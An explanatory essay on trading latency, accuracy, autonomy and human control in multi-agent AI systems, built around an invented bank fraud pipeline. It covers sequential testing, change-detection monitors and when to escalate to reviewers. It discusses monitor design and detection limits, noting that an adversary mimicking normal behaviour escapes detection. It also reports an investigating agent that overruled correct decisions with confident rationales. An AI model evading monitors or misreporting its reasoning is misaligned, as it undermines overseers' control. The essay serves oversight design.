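# Speed, accuracy, autonomy and control in multi-agent AI systems for high-stakes decisions

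## What is being traded, and in what kind of system

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents, or of agents and people, whose decisions depend on one another. An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as moving money, changing a record or steering a vehicle. People who build such a system for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences must decide in advance how long it may deliberate before acting and how much it may do before a person agrees. These choices affect latency, accuracy, autonomy and control, and builders can rarely get what they want on all four.

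### A payment and the agents that judge it

A bank, for example, has to decide whether to let each outgoing payment through. A scoring agent gives each payment a risk score almost at once, and on that basis the bank lets most payments through and blocks a few. The uncertain ones go to an investigating agent, which runs on a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI model behind chatbots) and reads the customer's recent history before giving a verdict. Whatever that agent can't settle goes to a human analyst. Passing a decision on like this is usually called escalation. The scoring agent is the bank's quick pathway, and the investigating agent and the analyst make up its careful pathway.

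The bank is invented, but its parts exist. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, tested an LLM agent on nine weeks of payment data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The sample had 16,140 transactions, 813 of them fraudulent. A conventional classifier (a statistical model trained on past transactions) answered in under a tenth of a second, while the LLM agent took about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average. Its designers intend the agent only for high-risk or ambiguous cases. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, built a system in which a classifier scores every transaction, an LLM agent investigates those with middling scores, and a policy determines which cases a human reviewer should see. Sharma used data simulated from the patterns of a real mobile-money service.

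The members of such a system depend on one another's output. Sharma's investigating agent has four sources of evidence, one of which is the classifier's score and the features that contributed most to it, so the agent's verdict is not an independent second opinion. An analyst who reads the agent's write-up depends in turn on both the agent and the classifier.

### The four quantities

Latency is the time from when a decision falls due to when the action takes effect, including any wait for a reviewer. If a case sits in a queue for two hours and an analyst then spends three minutes on it, the latency is a little over two hours. Published figures seldom measure this. The seconds in the Coinbase study are response times from the companies that host the models, and Tan and colleagues warn that they don't cover the full application. Most of the literature offers even less. In *Operational Evidence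 Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 sources on LLMs in fraud work and found none that reported a clean latency per decision, though Gabani concedes that a search aimed at latency might have turned up more. The human part of the wait is left out most often. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain that evaluations of systems that combine people and agents often ignore the time and effort the people put in.

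Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, and on its own it can be a poor guide. In the Coinbase sample, a system that let everything through would be right 95% of the time and stop no fraud. Evaluations therefore need to count false alarms (blocking a good payment) and misses (letting a fraudulent one through) separately wherever they differ in cost. One method in the Coinbase study gave the LLM a free-text memory of lessons from its past errors. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, this method caught 25 percentage points more of the fraud than the classifier did. It also blocked 41% of all transactions in a sample where only 5% were fraudulent, so it must have blocked more than 5,800 good payments. Misses also differ in cost from one another. The plain agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 5 percentage points more of the frauds than the classifier, but 7.6 points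 less of the stolen money.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's prior consent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it in much the same way and argue that it is the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow job. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, listed in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), links autonomy more closely to capability, with higher levels of autonomy arriving as AI becomes more general. The two views are largely compatible, since capability may well limit how much autonomy it is wise to grant, and the bank can still deny its best agent the authority to block anything.

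Control is the power of a person or a supervising system to set, stop or reverse what an agent does, in time to affect the outcome. An analyst who reads a complete log of a payment after the money has gone has no control over that payment. People can also exercise control long before a decision is made. The agent in the Coinbase study can only return a risk level from one to five, where four and five mean a block. A separate set of rules can turn some threes into blocks and release some fours, but can change nothing else. A second LLM proposes new rules once a week, a fixed program accepts only those supported by confirmed outcomes, and in live use a person may check them before they take effect. People therefore have considerable control over what the agent can do, even though no one approves individual blocks.

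A system's speed does not determine how autonomous or careful it is. The bank's system would be slow but highly autonomous if its investigating agent spent twenty minutes tracing money through a chain of accounts and then froze every account in the chain without asking anyone. It would be fast and tightly controlled if its scoring agent answered in a tenth of a second but could only hold payments above a limit that the analysts set each morning, and any analyst could lift the hold with a click.

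Latency and accuracy can also vary independently. When Tan and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 only the current transaction, it took 1.2 seconds on average and caught about 22 percentage points less of the fraud than the classifier. With the customer's recent history added, the same model took 1.4 seconds and caught 5 points more than the classifier, probably because it had better evidence rather than an extra 0.2 seconds. In Sharma's experiment, the slower component, an investigating agent, was less accurate. On a balanced sample of cases it was right 65.0% of the time, against 71.7% for the classifier alone. In most of their disagreements, the agent replaced a correct decision with an error, and it gave a coherent rationale each time. This result comes from one agent on simulated data, but it is enough to show that longer investigation does not always improve decisions.

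### Why the trade-offs are structural

The four quantities are separate, but they trade off against each other because of where the checks are placed. If a check comes before an action, the full time it takes is added to the latency. For example, a payment can't move until the check is over. This is true whether the checker is a language model or a person, and regardless of how well it checks.

The trade-offs are structural in that they come from how the bank has arranged the decision, so better components shift them without removing them. Tan and colleagues trained a much smaller model to do their agent's job, and it detected fraud about as well with a shorter response time. A better scoring agent would leave fewer payments in the uncertain middle, but payments sent to investigation would still wait, and the others would still pass without anyone looking at them. A component that was instant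 and never wrong would remove the trade-off between latency and accuracy, but the bank might still want a person to answer for the result.

Some disappointing systems can be improved without a trade-off, though. Sharma could have made the pipeline both faster and more accurate, at least on the sampled cases, by removing the investigating agent. A design that wastes time or includes a harmful check can improve in several ways at once, and trade-offs become unavoidable only after those flaws are fixed.

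The tightest link is between human control and latency. A human check usually adds latency because analysts are slower than software and the bank has few of them. They also spend much of their day on false alarms. Sharma cites an industry estimate that these take up about 27% of the working hours of teams fighting financial crime. Conversely, a bank that wants faster payments usually gets them by removing a human check, because that is the slowest step.

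The word "usually" allows for control that people exercise in advance. A limit set in the morning doesn't slow the afternoon's payments, but it relies on older information. In the Coinbase study, one week's outcomes could shape the rules only after a two-week lag, which allowed for the time it takes to confirm a fraud. A coordinated burst of 206 fraudulent transactions arrived in the eighth of the nine weeks, so no rule learnt from it could have taken effect before the test ended. The agent still caught far more of the burst than the classifier did, by comparing each payment with recent ones. But taking the check out of the payment's path had moved the delay to the rules, which are the part that people can inspect and veto.

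### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were describing such divisions of labour long before there were language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) put automation on a scale of ten levels. It dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, which a person could steer by hand or leave to a computer for short stretches. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, seems to treat automation as a matter of yes or no, defining it as a machine's independent accomplishment of a function that a human formerly carried out.

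At level one of the scale, the human does everything. At levels two to four, the computer offers a set of options, then narrows it to a few, then suggests one. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level seven, the computer acts and must then inform the human. At higher levels it reports less and less, until at level ten it acts and ignores the human.

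A single number, however, cannot show that a system is more automated at some stages of its work than at others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The bank might fully automate the gathering and analysis, leave the decision on large payments to an analyst, and automate the action so that one click blocks the payment and notifies the customer. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies on LLM agents in financial markets, uses a similar division into perception, memory, reasoning and execution.

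Automating the first two stages has no immediate effect on the customer, but the analyst then sees only what those stages pass on. Parasuraman and colleagues note that, in general, automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already reported that operators were getting "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

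Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy for AI agents has come into some use. Its five levels are named for the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a company's scheme for sorting its own agents by risk, adopts this scale and calls for stricter governance as the level rises.

### Approval before action and supervision with intervention

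Much of the dispute about human control is over which of two arrangements to use. Under approval before action, the system does nothing consequential until a reviewer consents. Under supervision with intervention, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The two differ most clearly in what happens if the person does nothing. At a bank, for example, a payment that needs approval isn't made, whereas under supervision the system's decision about the payment takes effect.

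By that test, Sheridan and Verplank's level five is approval. Level six is supervision because, after a built-in pause, the action goes ahead unless the human objects. Level seven is supervision only if the human, once informed, can still stop or undo something. Newer role names also differ in how much control they give. The "approver" in the ARC framework's summary approves actions only in specified risk scenarios, so everything outside those scenarios happens without approval. An "observer" can only monitor, which falls short of supervision with intervention because the observer can't stop anything.

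The bank could use different arrangements for different decisions. It could require approval before anyone's account is frozen and rely on supervision for single payments. The reviewer could also be an agent, since Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent. For example, the bank could have its investigating agent approve each block that the scoring agent proposes. This would take a second or two, whereas an analyst might take hours, but it would not increase human control.

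### What makes a decision high-stakes

Zou and colleagues want people to take over in high-stakes or sensitive cases. Here, a decision counts as high-stakes when the possible harm is large and hard to reverse, and there is a deadline. The problem is much easier if any of these conditions is missing. If the harm is small, the bank can act quickly and absorb the errors. If the harm is reversible, it can act first and put things right later. If there is no deadline, it can wait for the analyst. When all three conditions hold, the bank can do serious damage either by waiting or by acting prematurely, which means acting without sufficient evidence or authorisation when waiting would have changed the decision.

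Most payments are far from high-stakes. A transfer of a pensioner's savings to a thief is high-stakes because the loss would ruin the customer, the money may never be recovered, and the system has to decide before the payment settles. A false alarm can be just as serious if the bank freezes a family's account on the day the rent is due.

The two errors also differ in how easily the bank can detect them afterwards. When a fraudulent payment goes through, the customer usually complains and the bank learns of its miss, though perhaps weeks later. When the bank blocks a payment, it never observes what would have happened had the payment gone through, so it has to guess at many of its false alarms. Tan and colleagues had to use similar payments that their agent had allowed to estimate how many of its blocks were mistaken.

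## The mathematics of acting, waiting and asking

For each doubtful payment, the bank's investigating agent has to decide whether to act on the evidence it has, wait for more, or ask the analyst. Statisticians have studied the choice between acting and waiting since the 1940s, and their results show how much a given wait can improve accuracy. Deciding whether to ask a person takes only simple arithmetic, but the numbers it requires are harder to obtain.

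### How long to gather evidence

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that a payment is fraudulent, then checks one clue at a time. The customer has logged in from a new phone, which (to use invented figures) is four times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones, so the odds of fraud rise to 4 to 1. The payee is also new, which is five times as common in fraud, so the odds rise to 20 to 1. The payment would empty the account, which is three times as common in fraud, so the odds rise to 60 to 1. If the bank has told the agent to keep checking until the odds reach at least 55 to 1 for or against fraud, it now stops and blocks the payment.

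This procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald and Barnard developed independently in the 1940s. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, show that when the clues arrive in very small and frequent pieces, the test becomes the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options. In that model a running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate m, while noise of size s pushes it about, and the decision comes when the total reaches a threshold, +a for one answer or −a for the other. Two formulas then give the performance:

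error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2am/s²))

mean time = (a/m) · tanh(am/s²)

The term exp(2am/s²) is the odds of being right when the process stops. With m = s = 1 and a threshold of a = 2, the odds are about 55 to 1, which means about one wrong decision in 56. Because tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, the mean time for high thresholds is close to a/m, the distance to the threshold divided by the speed.

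| Threshold a (m = s = 1) | Error rate | Mean time | Fixed time needed for the same error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 4.40 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 | 7.90 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts errors from about 12% to 1.8% and raises the mean time from 0.76 to 1.93. Raising it to 3 adds almost as much time but prevents far fewer errors, because few remain. To choose a threshold, the bank must decide how much delay it would accept to prevent one error. The step from 1 to 2 is worthwhile if it would accept more than about 11.5 units of time, and the step from 2 to 3 only if it would accept more than about 68. Bogacz and colleagues show that there is also a single best threshold for other goals, such as getting the most correct answers per unit of time.

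The last column of the table shows a decider that always observes for the same length of time and then picks the more likely answer. To get errors down to 1.8%, it needs more than twice the sequential test's average time, because it spends as long on obvious cases as on hard ones. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all methods with given error rates, Wald's sequential test needs the fewest observations on average. But decision times in the model are skewed towards long waits, so a bank with a hard deadline will sometimes have to stop the test before it finishes.

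The proof also rests on assumptions that a bank can easily violate. There must be exactly two hypotheses, the agent must know how likely each clue is under either of them, and each clue must be independent of the others. An honest customer who has just moved abroad may have a new phone, a new payee and a large bill all at once, and an agent that multiplies the three ratios will count the move three times. For the same reason, the formulas' guarantees don't extend to a language model that spends another minute rereading the same five transactions. It may get more out of them, but it isn't drawing new observations.

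Better evidence saves the decider a lot of time. If m falls by half, the decider needs four times as long to reach the same error rate. This may be why the customer's recent history helped the Coinbase agent so much.

### How long before a monitor notices a change

Wald's test assumes that the right answer does not change while the agent gathers evidence. That is reasonable for a payment, which is either fraudulent or not. But a thief can take over an account that its owner has controlled for years. A monitor watching the account, or another AI agent, has to detect such a change quickly without raising an alarm at every unusual event.

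Factories first faced this problem with machines that drifted out of adjustment. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes two early solutions. Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. It ignores earlier measurements, so it can be slow to detect small changes. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises when an observation is more typical of the changed state and falls when it is more typical of the normal one. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold. The score can never fall below zero. Without that floor, six years of honest payments would push the score far below zero and delay detection of the thief.

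Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules for this problem that come close to the best possible. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, he showed that CUSUM itself does so as false alarms become rare, even when the change comes at the worst possible moment. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. Its delay is roughly

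delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

where γ is the mean number of observations between false alarms and D measures how informative each observation is once the change has happened. More precisely, D is the average logarithm of how many times likelier an observation is under the changed state than under the normal one (statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Each observation supplies D units of evidence on average, and a monitor that may give a false alarm only once in γ observations has to collect about ln(γ) units before it speaks up.

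Because of the logarithm, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. If each payment by a thief carries half a unit of evidence, a bank that accepts one false alarm per 1,000 payments will notice the thief after about 14 payments, and a bank that accepts one per 10,000 will notice after about 18. (The formula is an approximation that improves as false alarms get rarer.) Raising D to two units of evidence per payment helps much more, cutting the delays to about 3.5 and 4.6 payments. Even these delays may be too long if the thief can empty the account in two payments.

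When D is very small, detection is slow under any scoring rule. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a stream of random numbers whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is invisible to the eye, and an algorithm that is optimal for such problems took about 500 further observations to detect it. If the shift were ten times as large, each observation would carry a hundred times as much evidence. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that D is zero only when the two states produce identical observations. A thief who copied the customer's habits perfectly would therefore escape this kind of monitor, and one who copied them fairly well would take longer to detect.

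Itkin (2026) applied the formula to language models in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a study of detectors that read a model's answer as it appears and try to flag the point where the model starts making things up. Itkin estimated that each token (a word or part of a word) carries about 3.5 units of evidence. If one false alarm per 100 tokens is acceptable, the shortest possible delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

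Itkin attributes most of this gap to the detectors' scores, which use less than a quarter of the evidence in the signals. The figure of 1.3 tokens is uncertain, since the estimate of 3.5 comes from a simple statistical model that Itkin elsewhere calls the wrong one for these data. The false-alarm rate is also far too high for real use. The answers were about 120 tokens long, so a false alarm every 100 tokens would interrupt most of the sound ones. To interrupt only one sound answer in a hundred, the rate would have to be near one in 10,000 tokens. In theory, this only doubles the minimum delay, to 2.6 tokens, but real detectors were far slower than the minimum even at the higher false-alarm rate.

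### When the world changes during deliberation

So far waiting has used up only time, but the right action often loses value while the agent works out what it is. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) addressed this with a program called Protos, which they tested on simplified medical emergencies. They gave each outcome a utility that declines with delay, either by a fixed amount per second or by a fixed proportion. To set the rate of decline, they would ask a decision maker to imagine having the illness and being treated only after a certain delay, and then to say what risk of instant, painless death he would accept to be rid of the illness at once. The answers give the loss from delay in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) per second, and small risks of this kind can be converted into dollars.

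Before each further step of reasoning, Protos estimates how much the step is likely to improve the decision and compares this with the loss the delay will cause. When the expected gain no longer exceeds the loss, it stops and recommends the action that looks best at that point.

In one test the patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused by either heart failure or a loss of fluid. Doctors treat heart failure by removing fluid and fluid loss by adding it, so a mix-up could be fatal. In an average case, the value of treating heart failure decayed at a rate of 0.001 per second. Protos reasoned for 115 seconds and proved that treating heart failure was the better choice. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which raised the rate to 0.008. This time Protos stopped after 30 seconds and gave the same advice without a proof. At the faster rate, the treatment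 loses about 21% of its value in 30 seconds and would have lost about 60% in 115 seconds. In a different case, a possible respiratory emergency, Protos reasoned for 40 seconds instead of 20 when delay was made less harmful.

Horvitz and Rutledge found cases in which faster decay in a treatment's value made Protos deliberate for longer. As a treatment loses value, the probability of disease needed to justify it rises. This threshold can rise along with the program's estimate of that probability, which keeps the decision open. Because Protos also looked only one step ahead, it could rate each further step of deliberation as worthwhile even as its expected utility fell.

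The same idea has reappeared in work on language models. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores agents in simulated trading and fighting games by what an action achieves given the state of the world when the action takes effect, rather than when the agent began to think.

### When to ask a reviewer

Asking a person is another way to spend time on a better decision, so the bank can reason about it as Protos reasons about a further step of computation. Let e be the chance that the action the system is about to take is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, H the harm that a wrong action does, k the cost of delay per minute, and T the wait in minutes. If the system acts alone, the expected harm is e·H. If it asks, the errors that the reviewer misses still do harm, which comes to e·(1 − d)·H, and the wait adds k·T. Asking is therefore the better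 choice when

e · d · H > k · T

Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being wrongly approved, which would cause $100,000 of harm. Asking a reviewer takes 30 minutes, and each minute of delay costs $10. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, asking prevents $900 of expected harm and costs $300, so the system should ask. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, asking about the same payment prevents $136 of expected harm and still costs $300, so the system should act without asking. Asking the first reviewer is worthwhile for waits of up to 90 minutes, and asking the second only for waits of less than 14. The bank therefore has to measure both its reviewer's catch rate and the wait, T, including time in the queue.

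The product e·d is the chance that the review will turn a wrong action into a right one. If this chance is tiny, the review is worth little unless the harm H is large enough to make up for it.

This rule works much better if the system knows e for each case instead of only the average. For example, the 1% could be an average over payments of which nine in ten carry a risk of 0.1% and the rest carry a risk of 9.1%. For the safe payments, even the good reviewer prevents only $90 of harm, so the system should act. For the risky ones, even the poor reviewer prevents about $1,238, so it should ask. If the bank used the average, it would send every payment to the good reviewer or none to the poor one, and either way it would make the wrong choice for many payments.

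The rule also applies to AI reviewers, but it doesn't account for the harm a second opinion can do, as when Sharma's investigating agent overruled the classifier. If that harm is ignored, a second AI agent that answers in two seconds seems worth asking about everything, even if it catches only one error in a thousand, because the wait costs the bank only about 33 cents.

So the rule needs another term, for wrongful refusals. If the reviewer turns down a share f of the actions that were right, and each such refusal costs B, asking pays only when

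e · d · H > k · T + (1 − e) · f · B

Suppose the good reviewer also refuses 5% of sound payments, and each refusal costs $15,000, for example because a house purchase falls through. These refusals add an average cost of about $743 per case. With the $300 cost of delay, the total is about $1,043, which exceeds the $900 of harm prevented, so the system should no longer ask. When sound actions vastly outnumber wrong ones, as they usually do, the cost of refusing a small share of the sound ones can exceed the benefit of catching most of the wrong ones.

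*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) presents a method for deciding whether a human or an automatic system should detect failures. The method calculates the expected value of each option from its rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability that a failure is present, then selects the option with the higher value. Delay isn't among these inputs, so a designer who cares about it has to include it in the costs.

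In an invented example, a miss costs $100,000, a false alarm costs $1,000, and correct decisions cost nothing. The human misses 10% of failures and raises false alarms in 2% of normal cases. The automatic system misses 5% of failures but raises false alarms in 10% of normal cases. If failures are present in 1% of cases, the human's errors cost about $120 per case and the system's about $149, so the human is the better choice. If failures are present in 5% of cases, the costs are about $519 and $345, so the system is the better choice. The better choice changes even though both error rates stay the same, so a trial on a sample with an artificially high share of fraud could lead the bank to pick the wrong detector.

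The asking rule accounts for expected cost but not for accountability. The bank may want a named person to approve the freezing of an account even where the arithmetic favours acting at once, because the customer and the regulator expect someone to answer for it. That is a reason to ask, but when d is low, the approver can be blamed for errors without having had much control over them, since he or she misses 86% of them.

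The bank can put a dollar figure on stolen savings, but it may be unwilling to put one on a family's eviction after it froze their account by mistake. Its decisions will still imply a figure. If it won't wait 30 minutes for the good reviewer when the chance of error is 1%, it is acting as if the harm were worth less than about $33,000. Someone might reply that certain things shouldn't be done to people without a human decision, whatever the calculation shows. This position is coherent, and the rule is no argument against it, because people who hold it don't think adding up costs should settle the matter.

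The rule also considers only average losses, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 the same as a 0.01% chance of losing $10 million. A small bank might survive the first loss but not the second, so it could reasonably pay for more review than the rule recommends.

Disputes about design are mostly about the values of e, d, H, k and T. People who want a human to approve each action beforehand tend to assume that H is large and that d is closer to 0.9 than to 0.136. Those who prefer to let the system act while someone watches tend to think that k·T is large or that reviewers catch few errors. Monitoring also has its own d, which counts only the errors that the watcher stops in time. A design with both a quick and a careful pathway depends on the system estimating e reasonably well in each case.

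## The case for human approval before the action

The most cautious view is that a human must approve high-stakes decisions before agents act on them. At the bank, no agent could freeze an account without an analyst's consent.

People who hold this view differ over how much consent they want. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model picks a branch of the program, at the third it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs its own code beyond any limits that people set. Mitchell and colleagues reject only this top level outright, and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems over which people keep some control. If the bank's investigating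 agent had a fixed set of tools, it would be at most at the fourth level, so their thesis alone doesn't rule out letting it freeze accounts unattended. But their reasons apply to lower levels too, since they find that risks to people grow as people hand over control.

Zou and colleagues make a more economic case. They write the usefulness of a system as

U = V · S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a successful task, S the success rate, C_h the cost of the people involved and C_e the cost of errors. The right amount of human involvement is whatever makes U largest. They thought in 2025 that this was still a significant amount, and they concede that it will fall as AI improves. Someone could accept their whole argument and drop approval a few years later, and anyone who relies on it now has to estimate S and C_e afresh.

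Some arguments for prior approval work only if reviewers catch errors. Others would survive even if reviewers caught few.

### Delay as insurance

If the bank sends a pensioner's savings to a thief, it may never get them back, whereas after holding the payment for half an hour it can still send or refuse it. Zou and colleagues make a similar argument in response to complaints about slowness. They say that a slight delay is acceptable for many complex tasks if it makes success much more likely, and that a system can save time by asking people only at critical points.

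Human approval is useful, however, only if the reviewer stops bad payments. On the bank's earlier figures, with the cost of wrongful refusals included, asking a reviewer who catches 90% of errors is worthwhile once the possible harm exceeds about $116,000. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the harm has to exceed about $767,000, so the argument for approval is most persuasive when an error could be catastrophic.

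The argument also assumes that doing nothing is the safe option. That is usually true when the action is an outgoing payment. But when a thief is emptying an account, money keeps leaving while an analyst decides whether to freeze the account. Supporters of approval can reply that the bank could let the system place a short hold, which any analyst can lift, and require consent only for the freeze. That is a good answer where a reversible stopgap that does little harm exists, but not every decision has one.

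### Failures that nobody foresaw

Mitchell and colleagues warn that guardrails cover only what people anticipated when they set them, and that an agent's actions may each look safe and still combine in harmful ways. A person with common sense may see that a proposed action is absurd even though it breaks no rule.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems. The case shows how valuable a human check can be, but with a single faulty display, common sense might not have helped these people much. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary likewise has no other source to check it against.

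The reviewer's job is harder when several agents work together. Suppose one of the bank's agents raises a customer's transfer limit, another adds a new payee and a third releases a payment. Each step is routine, and an analyst who reviews them one at a time will probably approve all three, even though together they empty the account. To catch this, the analyst has to see the whole sequence before the money moves.

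Like the insurance argument, this one fails if reviewers miss the cases in question. But it gives the bank a reason to require approval for every action of a certain kind, instead of letting the system choose which ones to escalate. If a case is unlike anything the designers imagined, the system may assign high confidence to a wrong decision and therefore not escalate it.

### Habits of delegation

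A bank that lets its AI agents freeze accounts without human approval will probably have fewer analysts after a few years, and those who remain will have had less practice. Its customers will also have got used to decisions in seconds. If the agents turn out to be worse than the bank believed, it can't simply go back to human approval, because it won't have enough experienced analysts. A bank that requires approval from the start can relax the requirement later with less trouble, which is an argument for starting that way.

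The evidence that delegation is irreversible is mostly indirect. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites earlier work suggesting that people who depend on computers for their decisions can come to feel less responsible for the consequences. It also notes that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement armed forces consider acceptable. Neither point shows that delegation can't be reversed. Approval can be hard to reverse as well, since few managers would want to have removed a safeguard if a disaster followed. And approval preserves the analysts' skill only if they examine the cases, because an analyst who just clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is also forming a habit of delegation.

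### A person who could have refused

Requiring consent from a person who can refuse makes it easier to say who is responsible when a decision does serious harm. Zou and colleagues point out that existing law doesn't hold autonomous agents themselves accountable, which makes it hard to say whether the developer, the deployer or the algorithm is at fault.

This argument can hold even if analysts catch few errors. A doctor who misses a rare disease after a proper examination is still responsible for the diagnosis. Similarly, an analyst can be responsible for approving a freeze, provided that the analyst understood the case and was free to refuse. If analysts miss errors because the cases are hard, they are still responsible. But it is difficult to say that an analyst who had ten seconds and a one-line summary really decided anything.

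The debate on autonomous weapons has produced a theory of what such a person needs to understand. Campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over these weapons without explaining in detail what it means. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds, across a range of circumstances, to the reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A right answer for the wrong reason isn't enough. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but did it by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The bank's scoring agent would have the same fault if it flagged payments made at night because last year's thieves happened to work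 at night. It might catch plenty of fraud, but it would be tracking the time of day, so it would also wrongly flag nurses who make payments at night.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This understanding can come well before the act. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The same person must understand both things. Suppose the bank's engineers know that the investigating agent misjudges customers who have just moved abroad, but assume that the analysts make the real decisions. The analysts know that they will answer for any mistake, but overestimate the agent. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even though an analyst approves every freeze.

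Approval is therefore not sufficient for meaningful human control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think it is always necessary either. They argue that people can be in control from further away, through the design of the system, its surroundings and the training of its users, whereas some writers on weapons insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They still hold that a weapon that can't reliably tell civilians from combatants would be out of control if it could start attacks unsupervised. On their theory, prior approval seems to be one way to make up for a system that tracks the wrong things, so the need for it should shrink as tracking improves.

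Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, argue that letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong in principle, however good the machine is. Human approval could meet this objection even if the reviewer caught few errors, as long as the reviewer really made the decision.

Freezing a bank account is less serious than killing someone, but a family that can't pay its rent as a result may still feel that a person should have made the decision. It is harder to say when that person must be involved. If the family can quickly reach an analyst with the power to unfreeze the account, that may be all they can reasonably ask for, even if nobody approved the freeze beforehand. When the harm is irreversible, an appeal afterwards does little good, so the case for requiring human approval first is much stronger.

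### When approval only moves the blame

Someone in the analyst's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Zou and colleagues consider it an advantage of human-agent systems that the human supervisor can often be the designated responsible party, but on Elish's view this may be a flaw.

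Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person whose task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on is "in the loop" but not in control. They say that holding someone responsible may be unfair, and hard to enforce in court, if that person lacked the knowledge, capacity or opportunity to do otherwise.

Defenders of approval can reply that this objection applies only to bad approval. That seems right as far as it goes, because an analyst with independent evidence, enough time and real freedom to refuse is not a crumple zone. But the bank has an incentive to provide bad approval, which is faster and cheaper and still leaves someone to blame. Good approval also can't cover many cases. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each gets through 21 in a seven-hour day. If the bank sends 200, the analyst has about two minutes for each. Anyone who relies on this reply should probably want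 to require approval for far fewer decisions than a bank could nominally send to its analysts.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. To the same extent, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop the system safely.

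The powers listed in Article 14 would make an approver's consent meaningful, but they don't include consent itself. The article seems to let a lender's system decide on loans while a person watches and can reverse the decisions, as long as the oversight suits the risk.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

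The word "separately" matters because two checkers who make the same mistakes, as can happen when both look at the same blurred image, catch no more false matches than one. If each catches 13.6% of false matches and their misses are independent, the pair catches about 25%. A second checker also adds wrongful refusals. If each independently rejects 5% of correct matches, the pair rejects nearly 10%. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and in these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

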